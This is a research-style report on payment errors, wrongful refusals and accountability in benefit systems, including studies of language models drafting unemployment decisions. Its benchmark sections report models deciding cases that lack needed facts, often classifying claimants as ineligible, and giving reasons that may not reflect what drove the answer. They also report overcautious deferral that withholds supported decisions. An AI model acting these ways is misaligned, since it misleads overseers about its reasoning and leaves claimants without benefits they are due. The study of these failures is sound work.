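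About six years after the Phoenix payroll system launched, IRPP, a Canadian policy institute, reported that it had overpaid some 337,000 people by nearly C$3 billion in total. The government had recovered about C$3.09 billion by December 2025 and was still seeking C$487 million from about 113,000 people, an average of about C$4,300 each, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts to brace for wave of public service exits*.

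In late 2025, departments wrote to former employees warning that they might refer unpaid debts to collection agencies or the tax authority. Many had not known they owed anything, according to Curry's *Ottawa warns former public servants face collection agencies to recover Phoenix overpayments* (2025). The Global Payroll Association's *[Canada] Gov’t demands years-old Phoenix overpayments back from public servants* reports that a union leader called the recovery unlawful because of limitation periods.

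Karine Chawla, who works for Canada's transport department, told The Canadian Press that the government wants C$35,000 from her for overpayments going back to 2017 (CFJC Today, *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch*, 2026). She says most of it falls outside the six-year limit and that the total includes money she has already repaid.

Taxpayers have a fair claim to money that Phoenix paid by mistake, and the government has recovered over C$3 billion, so many employees accepted that claim or at least paid. But the government is relying on figures from a system with years of unprocessed changes. It should process every outstanding change to a person's file before sending a bill, since one of them might reduce or cancel the debt. The government also received any repayments, so it should have to prove how much is still owed.

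### Amazon's leave administration

Amazon's failures came to light after Tara Jones, a worker in Oklahoma, reported money missing from her pay. An internal investigation found that the problem had gone undetected for more than a year (Brancaccio, Conlon and Garretson, 2021, *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs*). *Amazon shortchanged workers on leave* (Axios, 2021) reports that the issue seems to have received attention only after one worker wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive.

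The New York Times' *Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem* drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents. For at least a year and a half, Amazon had underpaid new parents, people with medical crises and others on leave. Up to 179 other warehouses might have had the same problem, but that figure doesn't show how many people lost money or how much. The company was still finding and repaying workers in October 2021.

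The Daily Beast's *Buggy Amazon HR System Shortchanged, Even Fired Workers on Leave* describes other workers, whom Amazon fired after its software marked them as no-shows. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, blames poorly connected systems along with disregard for employees. When one program records approved leave and another checks attendance, a delay between them makes a parent at home with a newborn look like a no-show. HMRC made the same mistake when it treated a missing record of a return flight as evidence that a family had emigrated.

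The Week's *Amazon concedes its paid and unpaid leave system is 'deficient'* reports that Amazon had brought leave administration in-house after outgrowing its contractors, and that its own staff described the process as "prone to delay and error". Managers could have prevented some of the worst harm by checking for a leave request and phoning the worker before dismissing anyone for absence. Employees who really had abandoned their jobs would have remained employed for a few more days, typically without pay.

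### India's rural job guarantee

Under India's rural employment law of 2005, the government promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, with wages due within a fortnight. It was therefore responsible for both a welfare benefit and a payroll.

From January 2023, India's rural jobs programme required supervisors at most worksites to record attendance through a phone app, with two time-stamped, geotagged photos a day. If the phone had no signal or the second photo failed to upload, someone who had worked all day could have no attendance record and no wage. The app did not reliably stop fraud either. In July 2025 the rural development ministry warned that supervisors were uploading irrelevant pictures and photos of photos, and ordered local staff to check the images by hand.

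From January 2024, wages were subject to a second check because the government made them payable through Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, which requires a worker's identity number to match the job record and a bank account. In 2022–23, while preparing for the change, officials deleted about 52 million workers' names from the scheme, up from about 15 million the year before. The government attributed the deletions to causes such as duplicate or fake job cards, deaths and people who no longer wanted work. Some deletions were surely right, but a worker whose name is spelled differently in two records has much the same problem as a South African refused a grant because of an outdated database.

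In December 2025 Parliament passed a replacement law that raises the guarantee to 125 days and writes biometric checks and digital monitoring into the scheme. It also sets a budget allocation for each state and makes the state pay for anything above it. That gives state officials a new financial reason to put less effort into finding workers whom the checks have wrongly excluded.

### Should benefits agencies bear the doubt as employers do?

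The analogy works best for facts that an agency records, such as the payments it made and the forms it received. If Carol says she reported her new job by phone in July and the agency has lost its call log, the doubt should count against the agency, just as it would count against the café over her lunches. Otherwise the agency would benefit from keeping poor records.

The case for reversing the burden of proof is weaker for facts about people's lives, which claimants usually know better than the agency. A café manager can see whether an employee works through lunch, and the law requires the café to record her hours. A benefits agency has no such duty to record who lives with a claimant. Even Australia's strict rule reverses the burden only for matters that the employer had to record.

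*Mt. Clemens* lets a worker prove unpaid hours by estimate, but only against an employer that failed in its duty to keep records, and only after the worker has proved that some money is due. That rule doesn't support Robodebt, in which the Australian government estimated overpayments by averaging income. Robodebt used estimates against people who had no such duty, and often to establish that a debt existed in the first place. The estimates were also unreasonable, since few recipients with earnings had a steady income.

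Wage records fall between the two cases because the employer creates them, not the agency or the claimant. Australian employers must keep these records for seven years, and under Robodebt, the department asked people about earnings up to five years old. In most cases, then, the law required the employer to still have a record of the disputed pay, and the department had the power to demand it.

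## Language models as benefit adjudicators

Payroll programs and data matches work on dates and amounts, but many benefit claims depend on what someone wrote in a letter or told an interviewer. Until recently, software could do little with that material, so staff had to read it all. Language models can read it too, and several US states are testing or using them to question claimants, search the law or draft rulings.

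### What a language model adds to coded rules

Suppose a nursing assistant quits her job and writes on her unemployment claim form that the ward was never safe at night. In many states, a worker who quits can get unemployment benefits only if she had "good cause". A coded rule can process her explanation only if the form reduces it to a checkbox, such as "working conditions". A language model can identify the safety complaint in her written explanation, compare it with the legal test and draft a decision. It can do the same with a reply from the hospital that gives a different account.

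A coded rule can stop when a field is empty, but a language model produces a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. A file that omits whether the claimant complained to a manager looks much like a complete one. The model can detect the gap by comparing the legal test with the letter, but nothing requires it to make that comparison.

### The Colorado benchmark

Afane and colleagues at Stanford measured how often models detect that a case is missing facts needed for a decision. Colorado's labour department gave them its training guides for adjudicators, and they wrote 250 questions about the state's unemployment law, covering matters such as quitting, dismissal for misconduct and availability for work. In 56 percent of the questions, they left out one to four necessary facts, so the right answer was "inconclusive". The other questions included all the necessary facts.

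The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. Each system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance along with the question, so differences in access to the law can't explain the results.

| System | Complete cases decided correctly | Incomplete cases correctly deferred |
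|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |

On average, the systems deferred in only 15 percent of the incomplete cases. They did worst when few facts were missing. GPT 5.2 deferred in 70 percent of cases with four facts missing, but Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in 7 percent of cases with one fact missing.

Sonnet 4.5 classified the claimant as ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, or 68 percent, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The claimant's burden of proof on a new claim applies only after somebody has looked for the missing fact. It doesn't justify these refusals, because the model made them before anyone had asked the claimant.

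The instructions probably made the results worse, because they asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that the model could decline to give one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and nobody appears to have published a test of them on these questions, so the figures may not describe current performance. Newer models may still have the problem, however. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer when they should, and that making models larger helped little.

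### Why stricter instructions went too far

The researchers then gave the models much stricter instructions to check every legal requirement, avoid assuming unstated facts, and answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing. GPT 5.2 now deferred correctly in 90 percent of the incomplete cases. But its score on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent, because it began withholding decisions that the facts supported.

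A likely reason is that no file contains every fact that could matter. For instance, only some of the considerations in Colorado's guidance on pay cuts affect any particular claim. A model instructed to defer when information is missing can nearly always find a gap. It also has to judge which gaps could change the answer.

The trade-off was much milder for the other models. Gemini 3 rose from 15 to 65 percent on incomplete cases and lost only two points on complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both, though it still deferred in only 44 percent of the incomplete cases.

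Needless deferral harms claimants, who wait for money while an adjudicator asks the employer an irrelevant question. It does less harm than a wrongful refusal, as long as somebody follows up quickly.

### A checklist in three stages

The method that Afane and colleagues designed separates the search for gaps from the decision. It runs a model three times, with different instructions each time:

1. The first run reads the law and guidance and lists what a decision requires. It does not assess the claim.
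2. The second compares each item on the list with the file. It either quotes the passage that satisfies the item or marks the item as unaddressed, and then judges whether each gap could change the outcome.
3. The third reviews the work of the first two and can overturn it. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the missing fact. Otherwise, it goes on to a decision.

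Suppose the file on the Colorado worker whose hourly pay fell from $35 to $25 doesn't show whether she objected. The first run lists two requirements, that the cut was unreasonable and that she objected to it. The second finds the pay figures but nothing on whether she objected, and marks this as a critical gap. The adjudicator then gets a question for the worker, rather than a refusal.

The instructions also bar the model from counting silence against either side. If the claimant and the employer contradict each other on a decisive fact, the model must treat the conflict as a gap rather than pick the more convincing story.

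With this method, the system was right in 89 percent of complete cases and 89 percent of incomplete ones. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, which by itself had deferred in only 8 percent of incomplete cases, so how an agency uses a model can matter as much as which model it buys. Combining the method's three stages into one run lowered overall accuracy to 78 percent.

An 89 percent score means about 27 wrong answers out of 250. The same team used the same guides to write the questions and design the method, which may have inflated the score. The team also made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from clear, complete ones, whereas real files are full of vague and conflicting statements.

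They expect the checklist's advantage to be even larger in practice, because adjudicators in a separate Colorado trial asked for more facts in 87 percent of claims. That is true when the checklist is compared with models given basic instructions, but not with GPT 5.2 given the stricter ones. If 87 percent of cases were incomplete, GPT 5.2 would be right about 87 percent of the time, nearly matching the checklist's 89 percent. The trial also covered only workers who had quit, whose claims tend to need more questions than those from undisputed layoffs.

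### Colorado's trial with real adjudicators

That trial tested a different tool, which suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions for the claimant or employer but doesn't decide anything. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight Colorado adjudicators prepared questionnaires for old claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. They produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which ones had involved AI.

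The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with it. Yet all eight adjudicators called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly. They sent only 22 percent of its drafts unedited, and the reviewers thought the adjudicators' edits improved the questions.

In 54 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that the department had originally sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the originals. With only 90 comparisons, that gap could be due to chance. But reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that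 researchers were watching. An agency that compared its new tool only with its old files could easily credit the software with an improvement that people also achieved without it.

The tool may help some staff more than others. Two adjudicators reported that it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires those two wrote with it. Two people are too few to show that it would help new staff in general. The tool used a small model that could run on the state's own secure computers, so a larger one might do better. The trial assessed the questions but did not measure whether claimants got correct decisions.

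The project won a national award in 2026. RegLab (2026), the Stanford group behind it, credits the award to the rigorous evaluation, which is fair. But *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, an article by the project funder Arnold Ventures, refers to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions", and the trial found no such effect.

### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada uses a language model to draft appeal rulings. After a hearing, the Google-run tool reads the transcript and documents, checks state law and writes a draft ruling. The referee who decides the appeal must approve it.

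*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported that the tool had cut response times by up to 75 percent. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the department had not yet launched the tool and was testing it on old appeals, so the figure can't describe rulings that people were waiting for. In those tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the documents. The department's director said staff had fixed both problems.

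Officials expect the tool to draft a ruling in five minutes and the referee to spend another 10 to 30 minutes checking it. Without the tool, a ruling takes 10 minutes to several hours. The simplest appeals could therefore take longer with the tool, and most of the savings would come from complicated ones. But a referee is least likely to spot a document the tool missed in a complicated appeal after only half an hour, because finding it means rereading the file, which reduces the time saved.

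The department had begun using the tool by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said no one had reviewed when the system failed or when staff might have trusted it too much. She wants the legislature to pass a bill in 2027 requiring transparency about such systems. Lawmakers had also heard of people who were refused benefits and couldn't reach a human during their appeal, though the article doesn't establish that this tool was to blame.

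### Other uses in American agencies

New Hampshire uses its model at the start of a claim. Claimants see an open question about how they lost their job instead of drop-down menus. Google's Gemini then asks follow-up questions based on the answer and the law. It also questions the employer, then gives the adjudicator a summary with links to the original answers. Route Fifty's *New Hampshire's benefits program embraces AI amid modernization push* (2025) reports that a state official expected the assistant to be in use by about the middle of that year. The Century Foundation included it in a list of eight planned uses of AI, as in testing. The state doesn't appear to have published any results.

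Some agencies use models only to look up rules. Ohio's adjudicators can use one to search a 470-page policy manual, and officials say it has reduced research time (StateTech, *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews*, 2026). The best measured result for this kind of tool comes from a chatbot that helps caseworkers with programmes such as Medicaid and SNAP. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains in the hardest situations, although use tended to decline over time. The results may differ from those of Colorado's trial because a question about a written rule often has one right answer, whereas experienced adjudicators already know how to question a claimant.

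The Social Security Administration, which runs the main federal disability benefits, plans to use AI to flag possible problems in the written reasons for disability decisions and give adjudicators immediate feedback. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* predicts that this will save thousands of staff hours a year. In the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report Executive Summary* (2025), an expert task force recommended prioritizing human decision-making in these cases.

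AI can also affect a disability claim through the medical evidence. In April 2026, the agency sponsored a National Academies workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record*, that included a session on adjudicators' experiences with AI medical records. Magesh and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written clinical notes were often better than doctors' own but prone to factual errors. If such a note wrongly records that a patient can walk a mile, even an adjudicator who reads every page may refuse the claim.

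### Checking food assistance before payment

A model can also check a decision that a caseworker has already made. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, published in November 2026, estimates how far such checks could help states avoid the penalties for SNAP payment errors. No model read any documents for the study. It simulated the AI's flags as follows:

1. It began with official audits from 2024, in which auditors had recorded payment errors and their causes.
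2. It sorted the causes by whether the case file would reveal the error. A wage that a caseworker mistyped from a payslip would show up, but a job that the household never mentioned would not.
3. It gave each visible error an 80 percent chance of receiving a flag.
4. It added false flags until 80 percent of all flags pointed to real errors.

The study also assumed that staff would need five minutes to check a flag and would correct 80 percent of the real errors they checked. Without a flag, staff would spend ten minutes on each part of a file and have a 50 percent chance of correcting any errors there.

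Under these assumptions, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the penalty threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19.

Much of that advantage comes from the study's assumptions. Staff checking flags would correct one error about every eight minutes. If they instead searched parts of files without flags, and one part in five contained an error, each correction would take 100 minutes. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places when the study varied its assumptions one at a time, including the quality of the flags. Nobody yet knows whether a real model can find 80 percent of the visible errors with so few false alarms.

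Even a model that read case files perfectly would miss undeclared income, because the files contain no trace of it. For this reason, AI flags alone could not get Massachusetts below the threshold. The errors that a model could find are mostly the agency's own, such as typing mistakes, misapplied rules and information that a household reported but a caseworker ignored. Correcting them could help claimants, as when a caseworker overlooked a family's rent and the correction might raise their benefit. However, the simulation doesn't measure wrongful refusals, or how often false flags would delay payments or cause staff to demand more documents.

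### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Nevada's contract with Google requires the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, nine times out of ten. Two tools that each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 claims would both meet that target. But if a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, a tool whose mistakes are all wrongful refusals would do nine times as much harm as one whose mistakes are all wrongful payments.

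| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 | 10 | 820 |
| Tool B | 10 | 90 | 180 |

In the Colorado benchmark, the four systems were right in 75 to 91 percent of the complete cases where the claimant was eligible and 90 to 96 percent where the claimant was ineligible. Even with all the facts, they tended to make more mistakes about people who should have been paid, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

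Human adjudicators disagree with one another, so a claimant's result can depend on who decides the claim. A shared language model could reduce that unfairness, but it could also repeat the same mistake across many claims. Suppose 50 adjudicators divide 10,000 claims equally, and a certain rule matters in 500 of them. If one adjudicator misreads the rule, about 10 claims go wrong. If all of them rely on a model that misreads it, up to 500 do. After correcting the model, the agency would still have to find the people it had already refused.

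Repeated mistakes are especially dangerous on appeal. If a first decision is wrong 10 percent of the time and an independent appeal corrects nine in ten of those errors, only 1 percent of claimants who appeal end up with a wrong result. If the same model helps with both stages, it may misread the same rule twice, and the appeal would then correct far fewer errors.

A decision can also be right while the reasons given for it are wrong, which makes it hard for the claimant to know what to challenge. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla applied their checking software, which identifies the legal provision an explanation conflicts with, to 50 California food-assistance appeals. They report that it found violations in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. A failed check means the explanation doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be correct.

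Software like theirs can't show whether a model's stated reason affected its answer. A language model generates both its decision and its reasons as text, and the reasons may not reflect what led to the decision. In one Colorado example about drug use at work, models reached the right decision when the file met all five legal requirements, but standard models still gave a decision when the researchers removed one. The missing fact may therefore have had little influence on the original answer, even if the model cited it. Nevada could test its own tool in the same way, by deleting the fact on which a draft ruling relies and running the appeal again. If the ruling stays the same and gives no other sufficient reason, the referee should not sign it.

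## How errors are found: audits, appeals and phone lines

Nevada can know whether its drafting tool is right nine times out of ten only if staff check the drafts. Every agency must likewise check its own decisions to know how accurate they are. Agencies find their mistakes mainly by auditing a sample of cases or hearing appeals. Both methods miss some kinds of error, and an agency has little reason to correct mistakes that never appear in its figures.

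### The food-assistance payment error rate

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, publishes a payment error rate for each state every year. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* describes how the rate is calculated. Each month, a state draws a random sample of the households receiving benefits. Auditors reread each file, interview the household again, gather new information and work out the correct benefit. They ignore small differences, with a cut-off of $57 in fiscal 2025 and $58 in fiscal 2026, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025). The rate is the sum of the remaining overpayments and underpayments, divided by total benefits.

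The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together so that they don't cancel out. If a state pays ten households $200 each, but one should have received $100 less and another $100 more, its total spending is exactly right. Its error rate is still 10 percent, because $200 of the $2,000 was wrong. USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion in errors of both kinds.

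The error rate leaves out some of the largest losses because refused households aren't in the sample. If the state pays $140 a month to a family that should get $200, the $60 shortfall counts as an error. If the state wrongly refuses the family, the family loses the whole $200, but the error rate doesn't change.

### What states will pay from October 2027

Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under the 2025 budget law, states with error rates of 6 percent or more must pay part of the cost, starting in October 2027 in most cases. The table applies the first-year rules to a state that issues $2 billion in benefits.

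| Payment error rate | State's share | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | $300 million |
| Above about 13.3% | None yet | $0 |

The last row is an exception that gives the states with the most errors more time to improve. Alaska, whose rate was over 23 percent, will not have to pay until at least fiscal 2029, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). Because of this exception, a state at 12 percent could owe $300 million in the first year while one at 14 percent owes nothing. Brookings, a think tank, counts 35 states that may have to pay, 13 of them at the top rate. States can use their fiscal 2026 rate instead, so these counts may change.

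A state can lower its payment error rate by calculating benefits more accurately. It can also lower the rate by demanding more documents from households with irregular wages, whose benefits are the hardest to get right, and refusing those who can't produce them. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because managers who tighten the rules will see the rate fall and may conclude that the new rules work. AI reviews designed only to reduce the rate would also fail to distinguish more accurate payments from more refusals.

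States have a financial reason not to withhold benefits from eligible families, since even a state paying 15 percent of benefit costs would lose 85 cents of federal money for every dollar it withheld. But some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP to avoid the new costs. It is too early to know how most will respond. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out that the fiscal 2025 error rates mainly reflect how states worked before the law passed.

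### The separate measure for refusals

USDA checks refusals through a *case and procedural error rate*. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a national rate of 43.81 percent for fiscal 2024. State rates ranged from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia.

The 44 percent error rate includes procedural faults, such as sending a faulty notice to a household that was rightly refused, so it doesn't mean that 44 percent of refused households were eligible. The published table doesn't separate these cases from families who should have received food assistance. That makes the figure hard to use, although a rate this high surely deserves investigation.

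The new charges depend only on the payment error rate. New Mexico tracks both measures, and the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* sets a goal of 1 percent for errors in refusals. The state's federal figure for fiscal 2024 was 53.56 percent. Spending money to fix these errors does nothing to reduce the charges New Mexico may face, so the state has less reason to make them a priority, even though it is far from its goal. According to OPB, New Mexico's high payment error rate delays those charges until fiscal 2029 at the earliest.

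### Underpayments in Australia's age pension

An audit of Australia's age pension gave separate estimates for underpayments (A$1.33 billion) and overpayments (A$3.67 billion) between July 2021 and June 2024. Adding the two, as the American measure does, gives A$5 billion in errors, while subtracting them gives a net overpayment of A$2.34 billion. Neither total shows that more than a quarter of the errors, by value, were underpayments.

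Separate figures for overpayments and underpayments also let people weigh the two errors differently. The overpayments were larger, but the underpayments did more harm overall if a missing dollar harms a pensioner more than about 2.8 times as much as an extra dollar harms the public.

### Why appeals undercount errors

To appeal, people must know that something is wrong, and a pensioner who gets A$20 a fortnight too little may never notice. They must also understand the decision well enough to dispute it, and many Robodebt recipients who confirmed a correct annual income did not. They need time to find documents and attend a hearing. They also have to dare to challenge an agency they may depend on for next month's rent, sometimes at the risk of having to repay benefits if they lose.

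Several modest obstacles can together prevent most appeals. If 60 percent of wrongly refused people notice the mistake, 60 percent of those understand it, 60 percent of those have time to appeal and 60 percent of those are willing to, then only 13 percent appeal. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

A high success rate among the few people who appeal can't show how many others had good cases. The two agencies below have identical appeal results.

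| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 200 |
| Successful appeals | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Wrong refusals in total | 150 (1.5%) | 4,000 (40%) |

Most people with good cases appealed at Agency A, but only 3 percent did at Agency B. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, the results would show only that between 1.2 and 99.2 percent of the refusals were wrong. The same caution applies to the reviews of Australian aged-care assessments.

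### Mashaw's case for quality control

Jerry Mashaw, an American law professor, studied how the Social Security Administration decides disability claims and argued that agencies rely too much on appeals. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) summarises his argument that appeals are burdensome and reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. In his view, the fairness, accuracy and speed of decisions depend on how the whole system performs, so managers should monitor it continuously and correct the causes of error. He called this the "management side of due process".

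An agency can learn much more from a random sample of its decisions than from the same number of appeals. If it rechecks 200 random refusals and finds 40 wrong, it can estimate that about 20 percent of all its refusals are wrong, give or take 5 or 6 percentage points. It may also notice that 30 of the 40 people misread the same question on the form. An appeal would have corrected one person's claim and probably left the question unchanged.

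But auditing a sample does little for people whose files are not in it. If 20 percent of 10,000 refusals are wrong, correcting the 40 that the auditors found leaves about 1,960 people without their money. The agency can find some of them by searching for errors with the same cause, but others will have suffered one-off mistakes that only they know about. They still need to be able to appeal to somebody independent. Managers can also improve a measure without improving the service, a risk that Daw and colleagues acknowledge. Mashaw's argument is most convincing for errors that share a cause, which software tends to produce in large numbers.

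### How an unanswered call becomes a refusal

SNAP applicants must have an interview before they can receive benefits. Missouri's Department of Social Services expects most of them to arrange it by phoning a call centre. The federal appeal court's judgment, Shepherd (2026), in *Holmes v. Bax*, describes the process:

1. The department registers the application and tells the applicant to call within five days.
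2. If no interview takes place in that time, it sends a warning that the applicant must complete one within 30 days of applying.
3. After 30 days without an interview, it automatically refuses the application, however often the person has tried to call.

Mary Holmes applied in person in January 2022 and asked for an interview that day. Staff told her to wait for a call. When the department phoned the next day, she answered, but the call never connected her to a member of staff. She rang at least eleven times over the following month and many times spent more than two hours on hold. In February, the department refused her application because she had not been interviewed. After she sued, it interviewed her and eventually approved her for benefits.

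Holmes's file would have shown an applicant who didn't complete a required step. MiDAS similarly treated a failure to respond as an admission, but Holmes kept trying to speak to the agency and couldn't get an answer. Daw and colleagues report that nearly half of Missouri's refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. Some of those people may have lost interest or found work, but nobody could tell them apart from people who had given up while on hold.

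Missouri's official error rate for refusals in fiscal 2024 was 22.22 percent, about half the national figure. One possible reason is that auditors would count a refusal as correct if they found no interview on file. The published table can't confirm this, but the low rate doesn't prove that eligible people could get through for an interview.

A federal district judge ruled against Missouri in 2024. A year later, KCUR's *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order* (2025) reported the judge's finding that people had gone hungry because of hurdles the state knew about and had not addressed. The judge ordered the department to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and to deny no more than 20 percent of applications for lack of an interview.

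In August 2026, the appeals court agreed that Missouri had violated the due process rights of Holmes and another applicant, Denise Davis. *Goldberg v. Kelly* had protected people already receiving welfare, and Shepherd applied its reasoning to people applying for food assistance. A hearing after the refusal wasn't enough, because applicants needed food in the meantime. Giving them a real chance to interview would burden the state comparatively little.

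But the court also cancelled the statewide order, because the district judge had not considered whether another legal remedy would be adequate and because the order covered every applicant in Missouri instead of only those who had sued. Shepherd also held that individuals can't sue under the parts of the SNAP statute that require timely, accurate and fair service. The case has gone back to the district court, which may issue a narrower order. An overloaded phone line harms everyone who calls it, so a remedy for only the few people who sued would leave most of the problem in place.

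### Why hanging up doesn't shorten the queue

Call centres often plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang-A. It assumes that callers who hang up never call back, so each one shortens the queue. That may be true of shoppers, but people who need food will probably call again. Daw and colleagues built a model in which most callers who hang up return within hours or days. Other callers return because their interview led to a request for documents, or because their benefits are due for renewal. The model counts those who never call back as procedural refusals.

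At one Missouri centre, 52 staff spent about 22 minutes on each call. They could handle roughly 1,280 calls in a nine-hour day, but about 2,930 came in. In the model, only around 620 of these came from people newly seeking benefits, and the rest were repeat attempts, follow-up calls and renewals. The data didn't identify individual callers, so this split is an estimate that depends on assumptions about how soon people try again.

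The new model estimates that 194 staff are needed to bring the average wait below one minute, compared with 125 under Erlang-A. At another busy centre the two estimates were close, at 217 and 203. The largest gap in the study, where Erlang-A's estimate was 84 percent lower, was at a small centre where callers waited only about four minutes and Erlang-A fitted the data very badly. The study therefore provides good evidence that ordinary planning leaves one of the two congested SNAP call centres short of staff, and weaker evidence for the other.

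Missouri estimated that it needed at least 150 more people. According to the model, 50 more would be enough if the department also halved the length of calls, since that has the same effect as doubling the staff. This works only if the shorter calls settle as many applications. If a rushed interviewer forgets to ask about rent, the applicant will have to call again. The study also suggests renewing benefits once a year instead of every six months, but according to Shepherd, Missouri's renewals are typically annual already.

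Federal rules reserve eligibility work for public employees hired on merit, so a chatbot couldn't conduct the interviews. It could answer simpler questions, such as whether a document has arrived, and leave staff more time for interviews.

### New Zealand's unread forms

In March 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began annual checks that required about 330,000 people to confirm their circumstances by a deadline or lose their payments. Many replied on time but lost their payments anyway because staff had not processed their forms before the deadline.

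The ministry had expected a third of those who replied to report a change, but about 80 percent did, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). It had also planned for most people to reply online and for software to handle most of those replies. But only about 46 percent of the forms came in digitally, and staff had to handle about 80 percent of all reviews, Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports. A fault in email notifications added to the work.

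The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, with some people in both groups. That is equivalent to 9 to 11 percent of the 137,000 reviews completed by September. Some had their payments restored before the next one was due. Those on main benefits received an average of NZ$390 in arrears.

A separate mistake cost 16,270 older people their Winter Energy Payments. The ministry had meant to exempt them from suspension, but the exemption was left out of the law. A member of staff asked about the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began. More questions followed from staff, clients and MPs' offices, and each time the answer was that the system was working as the law required. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August. This supports Mashaw's view that handling complaints one at a time can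 hide their common cause. But an audit that compared each decision with the statute would also have missed the error, because the statute did not contain the exemption.

Staff had to go through about 51,000 files by hand to count the people affected by the backlog. The ministry could suspend payments on a large scale but could not quickly tell which suspensions were its own fault.

Any comparison between software and staff should count delays like these. Suppose staff assess 10,000 forms and wrongly stop 200 people's benefits, while their backlog causes another 900 suspensions. A program that processes every form on time but wrongly stops 500 people's benefits makes more than twice as many bad assessments, but it leaves fewer than half as many people without money they are due. How long the errors last also matters. New Zealand cleared its backlog by mid-August and paid the arrears, whereas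 a mistake in a program could continue for years if nobody audits its decisions.

The ministry could also prevent such suspensions without automating the assessments. It could pause the deadline when a form arrives and keep paying until somebody has read it, much as American unemployment agencies must do when they can't settle a doubt before the next payment. The deadline would then affect only people who hadn't replied, and the ministry would bear the cost of its own delays. However, it would need to know which forms had arrived, and MSD officials said in an older reply to written questions that they had no system for tracking this.

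## Who pays once an error is found

New Zealand's ministry paid arrears to the people it had wrongly suspended. Other governments have had to pay compensation. The law also sometimes lets people keep money that an agency paid them by mistake.

### When the agency paid too much

Suppose a clerk enters Carol's best quarter as $10,400 instead of $9,100. Her weekly benefit becomes $400 instead of $350, and after 20 weeks she has received $1,000 too much, although she reported everything correctly. Whether she must repay it depends on the country and the benefit.

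In the United States, the Social Security Act bars recovery of a retirement or disability overpayment from someone who was "without fault" if repayment would take money they need for ordinary living expenses. It also protects a person without fault if repayment would be "against equity and good conscience", for instance because they gave up something valuable in reliance on the payment. States set their own rules for unemployment benefit, and Michigan's statute lists the agency's own clerical error as a ground for waiver. SNAP is stricter, in that states must generally recover even overpayments they caused, though they may reduce a debt that a household could not pay off within three years.

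Britain used to protect people in Carol's position. For its older benefits, the government can generally recover an overpayment only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose a relevant fact. Parliament dropped that protection for Universal Credit, so the DWP can reclaim the money no matter who made the mistake. It can also choose not to. In 2023 the High Court ruled against it for pursuing more than £8,000 from a woman after officials had repeatedly assured her that she was entitled to the money.

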